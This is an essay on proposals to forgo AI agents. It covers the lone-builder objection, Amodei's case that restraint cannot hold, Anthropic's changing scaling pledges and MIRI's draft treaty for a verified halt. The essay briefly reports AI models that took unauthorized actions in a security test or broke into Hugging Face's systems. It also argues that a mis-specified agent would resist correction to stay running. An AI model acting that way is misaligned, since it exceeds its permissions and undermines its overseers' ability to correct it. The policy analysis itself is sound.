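# Forgoing AI agents when others may not: defection, verification and the comparison with alignment

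## Forgoing AI agents, and the objection that one builder is enough

Forgoing AI agents is one proposed way of reducing the danger from advanced AI. Developers would not build systems that pursue goals on their own, or at least not the most capable ones, and would rely on AI that answers questions and makes predictions. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is a prominent supporter. He said that the scenarios in which humans might lose control of AI or even die out all "come because we build machines that are agents", according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI*.

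The main practical objection is that one builder is enough to put everyone at risk. Suppose every company and government except one gives up agents. The exception can sell, or fight with, something nobody else has. If its agent slips out of human control, the people who held back are in as much danger as the people who built it. Restraint then looks like a bad bargain, because those who hold back share fully in the risk but get none of the gains. Game theorists would call the lone builder a defector, whether or not it ever promised to hold back.

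### What an agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by planning and acting over many steps with little human direction. For example, an agent can search for flights, compare them and book a cheap one, rather than just explain how to find one as a chatbot would.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of an AI agent. OpenAI emphasizes that the system does tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes that the language model chooses its own steps and tools. Lassiter and Bent instead grade systems on five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency of memory and intent over time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) also treats agency as a matter of degree, depending on intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning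 the range of actions open to the system. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Anyone who wants to ban agents therefore has to decide how much agency to allow.

Non-agentic AI answers questions or makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own in the world. Bengio and colleagues propose one such system, called Scientist AI.

Bengio and colleagues argue that developers do not know how to specify a goal without loopholes, and that an AI system may learn a goal that fits its training but diverges from what people wanted once it is in use. An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and gathers resources, so a capable agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction. Alignment is the attempt to solve this problem by making an AI system's goals and behaviour reliably match what its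 developers or users intend. Under an avoidance strategy, nobody builds the capable general agents that would need aligning.

Compute is the computing work used to train or run an AI system, counted in operations (FLOP). Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and inference is running the trained model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify it.

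The difference between training and inference matters because an agent need not be a separate kind of model. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sets out a scale of agent levels, with a line or two of sample code for each. On that scale, adding a short loop in which the model decides whether to continue turns a model that calls a tool into a multi-step agent. Companies do train models specially for agent work, but a crude agent needs only an existing model, some tools and the loop.

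### What exactly to forgo

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face would forgo fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and execute their own code beyond constraints set in advance. They would keep semi-autonomous agents, over which people retain some control. They argue that risk to people rises with the control a user hands over. This argument doesn't depend on agents having superhuman ability, so the proposal covers fairly ordinary software.

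A narrower proposal covers only highly capable general agents. Bengio and colleagues worry mainly about agency combined with broad, superhuman skill, and they point out that developers can limit any part of that combination. An agent with knowledge of only one field, few available actions or a short planning horizon is much less of a threat.

The narrowest ban covers only superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would commit each party not to develop or deploy such a system "by any means". The wording makes no exception for a superintelligence that is not an agent.

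All three proposals come late, because AI agents are already ordinary products by December 2026. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) had already documented 30 widely used ones. Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, had more than 5 million weekly users in June, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). By the end of September, Codex and a sister product, ChatGPT Work, had more than 35 million between them, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That week OpenAI also launched agents that take on ongoing responsibilities, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

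People are also giving agents longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) reports a nearly tenfold increase since the start of 2026 in the share of individual Codex users who had given it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), which reports a McKinsey survey, found that 40% of respondents from large organizations were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

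Forgoing agents now means either a cap, where today's agents stay in service and nobody builds stronger ones, or a rollback, where companies withdraw products their customers already depend on. The superintelligence treaty is a cap. Its lead author, Scher, expects in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep serving their existing models. The proposal of Mitchell and colleagues, read literally, looks more like a rollback, since Codex is designed to write and run code. A limit on highly capable general agents could be either, depending on where the drafters set it, and a limit that would be a cap this year may be a rollback next year.

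### The objection as an argument

Written out, the objection has four premises.

1. A builder who goes ahead alone gains a great deal.
2. The harm from that builder's agent, if things go wrong, falls on everyone.
3. Other people's restraint does not lower the builder's gain, and may raise it by removing competitors.
4. Nobody can detect or stop the builder in time.

If all four hold, somebody has both the motive and the opportunity to build, and everyone else's restraint does not protect them. This can happen even if most actors are not reckless. Suppose twenty actors could each build a dangerous agent, and each independently has a 5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious party decides for everyone because any one party can act alone.

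The strength of each premise depends on what people forgo. Anyone with a published model can build an ordinary office agent unnoticed, so premise 4 is close to certain, but when such an agent fails it usually hurts a user or a firm, not humanity. Harm to everyone is most plausible with superintelligence, but a builder using present methods would probably need enough chips and electricity for somebody to notice. The objection requires both harm to everyone and concealment, so it is most troubling for an agent that is powerful enough to endanger everyone but takes few enough resources to build unnoticed. How soon such an agent could exist depends partly on how much a shortage of compute slows AI research, which, as Scher notes, nobody has publicly established.

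The four main answers to the objection differ over which of its premises they accept. People who think that restraint cannot hold accept all the premises. If they are right, the remaining hope is to make premise 2 false by making agents safe, which is the task of alignment.

Supporters of a verified worldwide halt agree that a lone builder could gain and would put everyone in danger. A footnote in the draft agreement describes a single superintelligence built by a non-member as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. But supporters think others could catch the builder in time. They rely on verification, the methods by which one party gains justified confidence that another is keeping to a rule.

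Those who favour non-agentic AI mainly try to reduce what a builder would gain from an agent. If systems without goals can supply much of the medicine and science that people want from AI, an agent adds less, and states give up less by agreeing not to build one. This weakens premise 1 but not premise 4. Bengio and colleagues still describe global coordination as the only solution to the race.

The last group would rely on threats. They too think someone can stop the builder, but they expect rival states to do it without a treaty, by sabotage if necessary. A builder who foresees sabotage also has less to gain from starting.

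A separate doubt about premise 1 is that a state gains a decisive advantage from its AI only if it stays in control of the AI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

### Who the one builder might be

The "one builder" could be any of several very different parties. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, plans for three: a covert state project, an established company, and rogue academics or other researchers with few resources. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a fourth, a state that never signs the agreement.

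A covert project is a hidden development effort by a party that claims to comply. Scher's example is a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Such a project needs chips that nobody has counted, a site and a power supply that do not stand out, and researchers who keep quiet. As AI systems take over more of the research, a government may need fewer people who might reveal the project, and Scher considers AI researchers much harder to detect than human ones.

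An open holdout needs a supplier of chips and enough time to build, but not secrecy. Finke assumes a treaty that the NATO members and China have signed, and imagines a state outside it, previously far behind, that acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about 4 months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one would take 12 months. Finke therefore recommends that members be free to withdraw on 4 months' notice, so that they can stay ahead. This is a sensible precaution, but it means a holdout could end everyone's restraint before training anything.

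An established company already has the staff, the chips and a working model. It also has a known address and managers whom a court can send to prison, and Scher describes such organizations as generally law-abiding. To defect, it would need a government that chooses not to enforce the rules or a way to pass off forbidden research as permitted work. Disguise is plausible because the two kinds of work are very similar at an AI company.

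A small group that only wants an agent needs the least, because it can download an open-weight model and run it in a loop. Bengio and colleagues concede that even a system designed to be non-agentic offers limited protection against this, since a user can ask it what to do next to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again.

Going beyond the published models is harder, because the group needs new ideas and a way to test them. Scher cites Barnett's analysis of the algorithmic innovations in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took less computing hardware to develop than the equivalent of eight Nvidia H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and finding out which takes far more compute. If such groups make any progress,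 he expects it to be slow or to come through some new paradigm.

A rule that stops one of these builders can have no effect on another. Finke assumes a limit on the compute that anyone may use to train a model. This works best against the company, because inspectors can visit its data centres. The holdout never accepted the limit, and the small group with a published model never comes near it, because the group does only inference and no training. Finke also points out that developers who obey the limit still make progress, because better data and algorithms let them get more from the same compute. For this reason, Scher wants restrictions on research as well as on chips.

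Criminalizing the research would help deter companies and academics. Scher informally guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the estimate speculative. The threat of prison would do much less to deter scientists whose own government has ordered the work. The draft treaty would deny AI chips to holdouts, but this does nothing about chips that a member state has already hidden. Governments could also ban companies from releasing new open-weight models. This would slow the small groups down, but it would not recover models already published, because copies are on private machines around the world.

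## The view that restraint cannot hold

Some people think somebody will build capable agents whatever everyone else decides. If so, a company or country that holds back affects who builds them, and perhaps when, but not whether they are built.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the case for this view in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. His subject is "powerful AI", which by his definition is an agent, since people can give it a task that takes days or weeks and it does the work by itself.

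Amodei calls the idea of stopping powerful AI, or even slowing it much, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe is simple, since powerful AI emerges almost spontaneously from enough data and computation, so no company can protect the world by keeping it secret. If one company declines to build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If all the companies in democratic countries stopped, by agreement or because the law required it, authoritarian countries would keep going. Amodei doesn't see how anyone could persuade those countries to stop, because AI has enormous economic and military value and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a promise to stop.

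The part of this view about companies has good support from their own employees. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", acknowledging that no lab can slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure".

The part about states is weaker because it depends on the current lack of enforcement, which could change. Amodei is generally sceptical about international cooperation, but he thinks countries might agree on restraints against AI-assisted biological weapons, since even dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks. Dictatorships presumably don't want an AI that escapes their control either. The two cases may differ because a government can hope to control a powerful agent and benefit from it, but has nothing to gain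 from a bioterrorist attack.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had made a similar claim in 2022. He wrote that the world can't just decide not to build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability or more), because processors are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If all the powerful actors held back, he argued, they would only postpone this, because weaker actors would need less and less hardware to reach that point.

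Yudkowsky allowed one exception, a complete worldwide halt to progress in hardware and software. He later called for something close to it in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, and his institute now supports a treaty.

He also thought alignment was not on course to succeed, so he never concluded that careful people should build agents. To justify building them, one has to believe not only that restraint will fail but also that somebody can make agents safe in time. Amodei thinks the odds of that are good.

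### Why agents would displace tools

An older essay, Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives reasons why people would abandon restraint on agents in particular. Gwern was answering Holden Karnofsky, who had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates and displays the best route but lets the driver decide whether to take it. Karnofsky called such a system a tool, and thought it could be extraordinarily useful while being much safer than an agent.

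Gwern argues on economic grounds that the person who approves each step becomes the bottleneck. Suppose the AI's part of a job takes 30 minutes and a human checker needs another 30. Removing the checker makes the job twice as fast. If a better AI does its part in 3 minutes, the job takes 33 minutes with the checker and 3 without, so removing the checker makes it eleven times as fast. The better the AI gets, the larger the speedup a business gives up by keeping a person involved.

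The person may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, Gwern writes, victories increasingly came from human errors that the opposing program could exploit, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. Finding the point on a line where "no" turns into "yes", to within a thousandth of the line's length, takes on the order of a thousand randomly placed examples. A learner that picks its own examples can halve the remaining interval each time and needs about ten. His larger example is AlphaGo, the Go program, which learned to predict human moves and then rose from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. He adds a short proof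 that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent that takes no actions except giving answers is a tool, so an agent can match any tool, provided it has enough data to learn when not to act.

The economic argument seems to me the stronger of the two.

Many of Gwern's examples of "action" take place inside a computation or a training run, such as deciding which part of an image to examine or which data to train on. A system can do these things without pursuing goals in the world, so a developer of non-agentic AI could use the same techniques. Much of a current model's ability also comes from predicting a fixed body of text, before anyone trains it to act. Gwern lists a dissenter, Eric Drexler, who expects narrow tools to win economically.

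The tens of millions of users of OpenAI's agents suggest that the market has so far moved toward agents, as Gwern expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, which supports a halt, agrees with him that labs make AI agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. Gwern calls a world of tool AIs a "highly unstable equilibrium", but laws hold many unstable arrangements in place. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there.

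### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic once promised to hold back regardless of what its competitors did. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company had to have matching safeguards, and it would have to pause training or deployment if they weren't ready.

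Anthropic removed that pledge on February 24, 2026. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) reported that the old policy had partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Anthropic introduced its third level of safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. But the danger thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Governments moved slowly, and one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for later levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

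Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that developers face a "collective action problem", because the danger to society depends on what all of them do. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, Anthropic argues, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

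Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone. Appendix A of version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 8, 2026, contains the promises that depend on what competitors do. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that help double the pace of AI progress.

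| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
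| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay in the situation the lone-builder objection describes, where a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic may still choose to pause then. Since April the policy has made clear that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

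The episode is weaker evidence for the view than it first appears. Anthropic gave up the pledge because it forecast a situation in which it pauses and careless rivals go on, which it acknowledges "has not yet arisen". The pledge was also never quite unconditional. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal post, notes that earlier versions of the policy always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones.

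Six months later, Anthropic did pause training of its unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one of them, a model took unauthorized actions during a British government security test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face. A leading company can evidently stop for a few weeks without ruin, at least when its main rival has just done the same, but this doesn't show that it could stop for a year. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

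### Building agents carefully, with a lead

Amodei recommends building powerful AI and making it safe through better training, research into what happens inside models, and monitoring of models in use. To allow time for this work, he would slow down authoritarian countries by having the United States and its allies refuse to sell China advanced chips or the machines for making them. Democratic countries could then use their lead to build more carefully and still finish first. He expects this to give them a few extra years at most, because China will eventually make its own chips.

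The chip plan is hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody can enforce restraint. If chips are the greatest bottleneck, as he says, whoever controls the supply has some power over every builder who needs a lot of them. A defender could answer that America can deny chips to China but China can't do the same in return, so China has little reason to join a halt that only its rival can enforce.

Amodei would use law to manage the race within democracies. In January he favoured starting with transparency rules, such as California's SB 53, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. By June he wanted much more, arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that government action was at least a year behind the technology. He now wants compulsory testing by outside experts and an agency that can block or withdraw dangerous models, much as aviation regulators inspect aircraft,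 according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Governments can already restrain domestic companies when they choose to. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes how the US Commerce Department required Anthropic on June 12 to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models. The claim that restraint cannot hold is therefore mostly about foreign states and builders too small for a regulator to notice.

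The plan also needs alignment to keep up with scaling. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### Whether to believe the prediction

Predicting that everyone will build AI agents can help make the prediction true. If each company expects the others to go ahead, each has a reason to do the same, and the resulting race seems to confirm what they expected. For example, *LLMs as a Planning Overhang* considers restricting agents and keeping language models as tools, but rejects the idea on the grounds that people will make agents anyway. It then suggests that researchers might speed up work on agents, so that agents arrive before the planning abilities they could exploit have grown too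 large.

The research organization GovAI had a similar worry about Anthropic's new policy, warning in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI still thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make promises it won't keep. That is a fair reply, since a pledge doesn't reassure people who expect it to lapse.

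This objection has much more force for American companies than for China. A few American companies watch each other closely, and their expectations changed quickly in 2026. In June Anthropic called for a coordinated way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development (Quartz, 2026). In July Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks Washington to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. The statement isn't a commitment to stop, but it is far from the view that restraint is "fundamentally untenable". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that antitrust law might prevent companies from agreeing to pause, so those that want to coordinate may still need a government's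 help. China's government is unlikely to decide whether to build agents on the strength of an American executive's essay.

Amodei also profits from building AI. According to Nolan, by early September Anthropic was reportedly preparing for a trillion-dollar initial public offering. By Amodei's argument, Anthropic should carry on with its business, and the export controls he supports would hold back its Chinese competitors. When he called for stricter regulation in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted rules that would lock in its dominance.

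In his defence, Amodei lists AI companies among the actors that might misuse AI to seize power, and he and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to build powerful AI, once held much the same premise. The argument could be sound whoever makes it, but outsiders can't easily check some of its steps, especially how soon rivals would catch up if Anthropic stopped. Amodei's word should count for less on those steps because he has a stake in the conclusion.

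The remaining objection is that nobody knows whether restraint would fail. Amodei criticizes people who are sure that AI will seek power, saying they mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof, but his own case about authoritarian states is also an argument from incentives. No government is publicly known to have made a serious, verifiable offer to halt, so none is known to have turned one down. Amodei disclaims certainty at the start of his essay but expresses little of that doubt in the passage on stopping.

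His defenders can reply that "at least one of many will build" is more likely to be right than almost any forecast about alignment, because only one has to. If twenty actors each have a 5% chance of building, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. But that calculation assumes that the actors decide independently and that nobody stops them, and a working agreement would change both. The prediction is also safest without a deadline. Somebody will very likely build powerful agents eventually, but it is much less clear that anybody would do so within five years of a serious international effort to prevent it. Those five years might help alignment researchers a great deal, and Amodei himself wants to gain a few years.

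Building safe agents does not remove the need to restrain other people. Amodei concedes that the worst AI companies can endanger everyone even if the best have excellent practices, and he sees legislation as the only solution. His plan therefore has to restrain the least careful builder too, through law at home and chip controls abroad. Once those controls stop working, the plan relies on whatever power the democracies have gained from being ahead in AI.

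## The view that a verified worldwide halt is possible

Supporters of a worldwide halt would also use control over chips to restrain builders, but in their own countries as well as in rival ones. They want restraint that covers everybody and that governments can check, because one builder is enough to endanger everyone.

The most detailed design is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It contains a treaty text of fifteen articles and a commentary that explains the choices and cites precedents, mostly from nuclear and chemical arms control.

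### What partial restraint would buy

The drafters estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both figures are rough, since the drafters cite a comparison of countries' models by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis but show no calculation.

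The figures are for reaching the present frontier, and the drafters say it is unclear how much longer superintelligence would take. But that has little effect on how long an American halt would delay it. Suppose the leading American company is four years from superintelligence, and a Chinese company working at the same speed is six months behind. If the Americans stop, superintelligence arrives in four and a half years instead of four. The delay would be longer if the followers relied on copying the leader, and shorter if the leader's researchers moved abroad.

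A halt by the two leading countries would gain a couple of years, which is close to what Amodei hopes to gain from chip controls. But the drafters think the world may need decades, which makes such a halt far too short. Each new member only postpones the danger until the next builder outside the agreement catches up. Most of the benefit therefore comes from covering the last few countries able to build, so worldwide coverage is the central requirement.

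A worldwide halt would not require every country to sign. The drafters think the United States and China together could persuade nearly all the others to join and suppress AI development in the rest enough that it posed no threat. Abecassis, one of the four drafters, compares the arrangement to a defensive military coalition and cites former enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat.

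### How the agreement would work

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so either could block a decision. A technical body under the council would track chips, approve training runs and keep the list of restricted research. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change the limits for thirty days without waiting for the council's approval.

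The drafters would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but they limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with monitoring, approved methods and the written consent of American and Chinese inspectors on site |
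| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in a monitored site |

The ban on training starts slightly below the scale at which developers were already training models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, was trained with about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from greatly improving them.

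The drafters chose the limit on clusters to fit the limits on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. At a realistic but optimistic speed, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. A university laboratory could therefore do small training runs on its own premises, but a banned run on a cluster that size would take about two years. These numbers hold only for the algorithms of 2025, and the technical body would have to lower the limits if algorithms improved.

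Members would have 120 days to put all their larger clusters in declared sites, though according to an appendix, registering the smallest of these would probably take authorities until the second year. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them remotely. Inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models or doing other permitted work, and would have the chips switched off if they couldn't tell.

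Because better algorithms would make the limits on chips less effective, the draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips and ways of making them. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal. The drafters call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but think it necessary in this case.

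The draft does not ban AI agents as such. A company could presumably keep running an existing model in a loop, though the technical body would watch for new prompting methods that made old models much more capable. The drafters judged, as of August 2025, that running existing models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. They concede that once a model can automate a large part of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which is more invasive and harder to verify. Agents now take on long tasks, so a halt agreed in December 2026 would probably need some controls on inference from the start.

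### Countries outside the agreement

A country that refused to join would have trouble buying the hardware. Members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines for making them, and would need approval to sell it other advanced chips. It could still rent monitored computing power in a member country. Countries that joined could own and make AI chips under supervision, which the drafters intend as a reason to sign.

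If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack the facilities by cyber or military means. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that states that understood the danger might attack even without a treaty, and that the agreement would give them alternatives.

To leave the agreement in the MIRI draft, a member would have to give twelve months' notice, surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and accept that others might still use force against it if it began building. Finke's proposal would let members leave on four months' notice so that an outsider could not overtake them. The MIRI draft relies on stopping the outsider, so its members have less need to leave quickly and more reason to worry that one departure will set off others.

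The exit rules look workable for a small country, but it is hard to see who would make the United States or China hand over its chip factories. The drafters acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from pursuing nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention a stronger option but leave it out of the text. Under that option, each superpower could use preinstalled switches to permanently shut down the other's chips.

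### Starting and ending the halt

The drafters don't expect governments to sign all this at once. They sketch a hypothetical path in which the United States and China would first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals, and would begin tracking chips at home and researching verification methods. They would then make confidential yearly disclosures about their most important AI systems and warn each other of large training runs. Next, they would negotiate limits and test the inspections on each other. The halt would become binding and spread to other countries only after that.

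Arms control has often developed in steps like these, and the early ones would be worth having even if the later ones never came. But the drafters warn that while governments wait, chips spread to more places and states may build secret data centres. The path that looks most politically realistic could therefore make the treaty harder to enforce by the time it takes effect.

The halt would have no fixed end date. The drafters suggest that governments might lift it once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving the problems they faced and experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also want protection against misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build it. The drafters think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

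Somebody would still have to decide that the conditions had been met, and MIRI acknowledged in a January 2024 strategy update that regulators might find this difficult. The update mentioned an alternative proposal by Nate Soares, a senior figure at the institute, that researchers give up building general AI from scratch and work on enhancing human intelligence or emulating human brains. He thought the risks would be far lower and success much easier to recognize.

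### Why MIRI changed its mind

MIRI spent most of its history trying to solve the problem without governments. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said that civilization wasn't handling the problem and that he didn't particularly expect this to change, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it".

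By 2020 Soares had concluded that MIRI's latest research programme had "largely failed". But MIRI's leaders still had more hope in alignment than in a treaty, because a treaty would obviously be hard to enact and enforce. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that restraint by the powerful would only postpone the danger, so he looked for a technical way to stop everyone else. Somebody would have to align a powerful AI and use it for a "pivotal act", meaning an action drastic enough to prevent anyone, including a lone builder, from building a dangerous one. His example was destroying the world's graphics processors. He said he didn't advocate this, but used it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

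MIRI changed its priorities in 2023 and made an international halt its main policy goal. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected, which made them think there was less time. The public and policymakers also took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. At a US Senate forum, for example, the majority leader opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom. MIRI still described efforts to bring about a halt as "very unlikely to save us", but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work. If governments weren't ready to halt, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later.

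MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the institute as "increasingly pessimistic" about solving alignment in time and more hopeful about intergovernmental agreements, "relatively speaking". Because this hope was only relative, MIRI's change of strategy is weak evidence that a halt would succeed, though it is fairly good evidence of how badly MIRI thought alignment was going. The public conversation had improved by 2023, but the methods of enforcement were still mostly unwritten.

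The 2025 draft responds to Yudkowsky's older argument by limiting research. He had allowed one exception to that argument, a complete halt to progress in hardware and software, and the limits are meant to bring about such a halt.

Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the change at MIRI, writing in a footnote to the strategy update that research was the institute's greater advantage beyond the short term. She expected more from influencing AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. A commenter on the update objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that breakthroughs such as special relativity can arrive suddenly. Someone defending MIRI's position replied that they would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that alignment won't be solved in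 time. People who are more optimistic about alignment can therefore accept all of MIRI's claims about the lone builder and still reject its conclusion.

### Two other proposals for a ban

Anthony Aguirre, of the University of California, Santa Cruz, and the Future of Life Institute, proposes a limit more closely tied to agency. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay he revised in March 2025, calls for preventing the development of both human-level general AI and superintelligence. His concern is systems that combine intelligence, generality and autonomy. TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, an account of an interview with him, defines intelligence as matching or exceeding human performance, generality as working across many domains, and autonomy as pursuing goals independently. The essay's website, of the same name, argues that nobody should build systems with high levels of all three until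 people can guarantee that those systems are secure.

By this test, chess programs and self-driving cars are acceptable because they aren't general. A very capable system that could answer questions on any subject might also pass, as long as it only responded to questions and pursued no goals. The MIRI draft would ban that system if training it took more than 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the technical body made an exception.

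Aguirre's line matches the concern about agents more closely than a compute limit does, and it would let people keep more of the benefits of AI. But a simple loop can add autonomy to a system after training. Although a compute limit is cruder, an inspector can apply it without judging whether a system has goals.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is much less detailed. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably. It sets no compute limits and does not specify who would enforce the ban.

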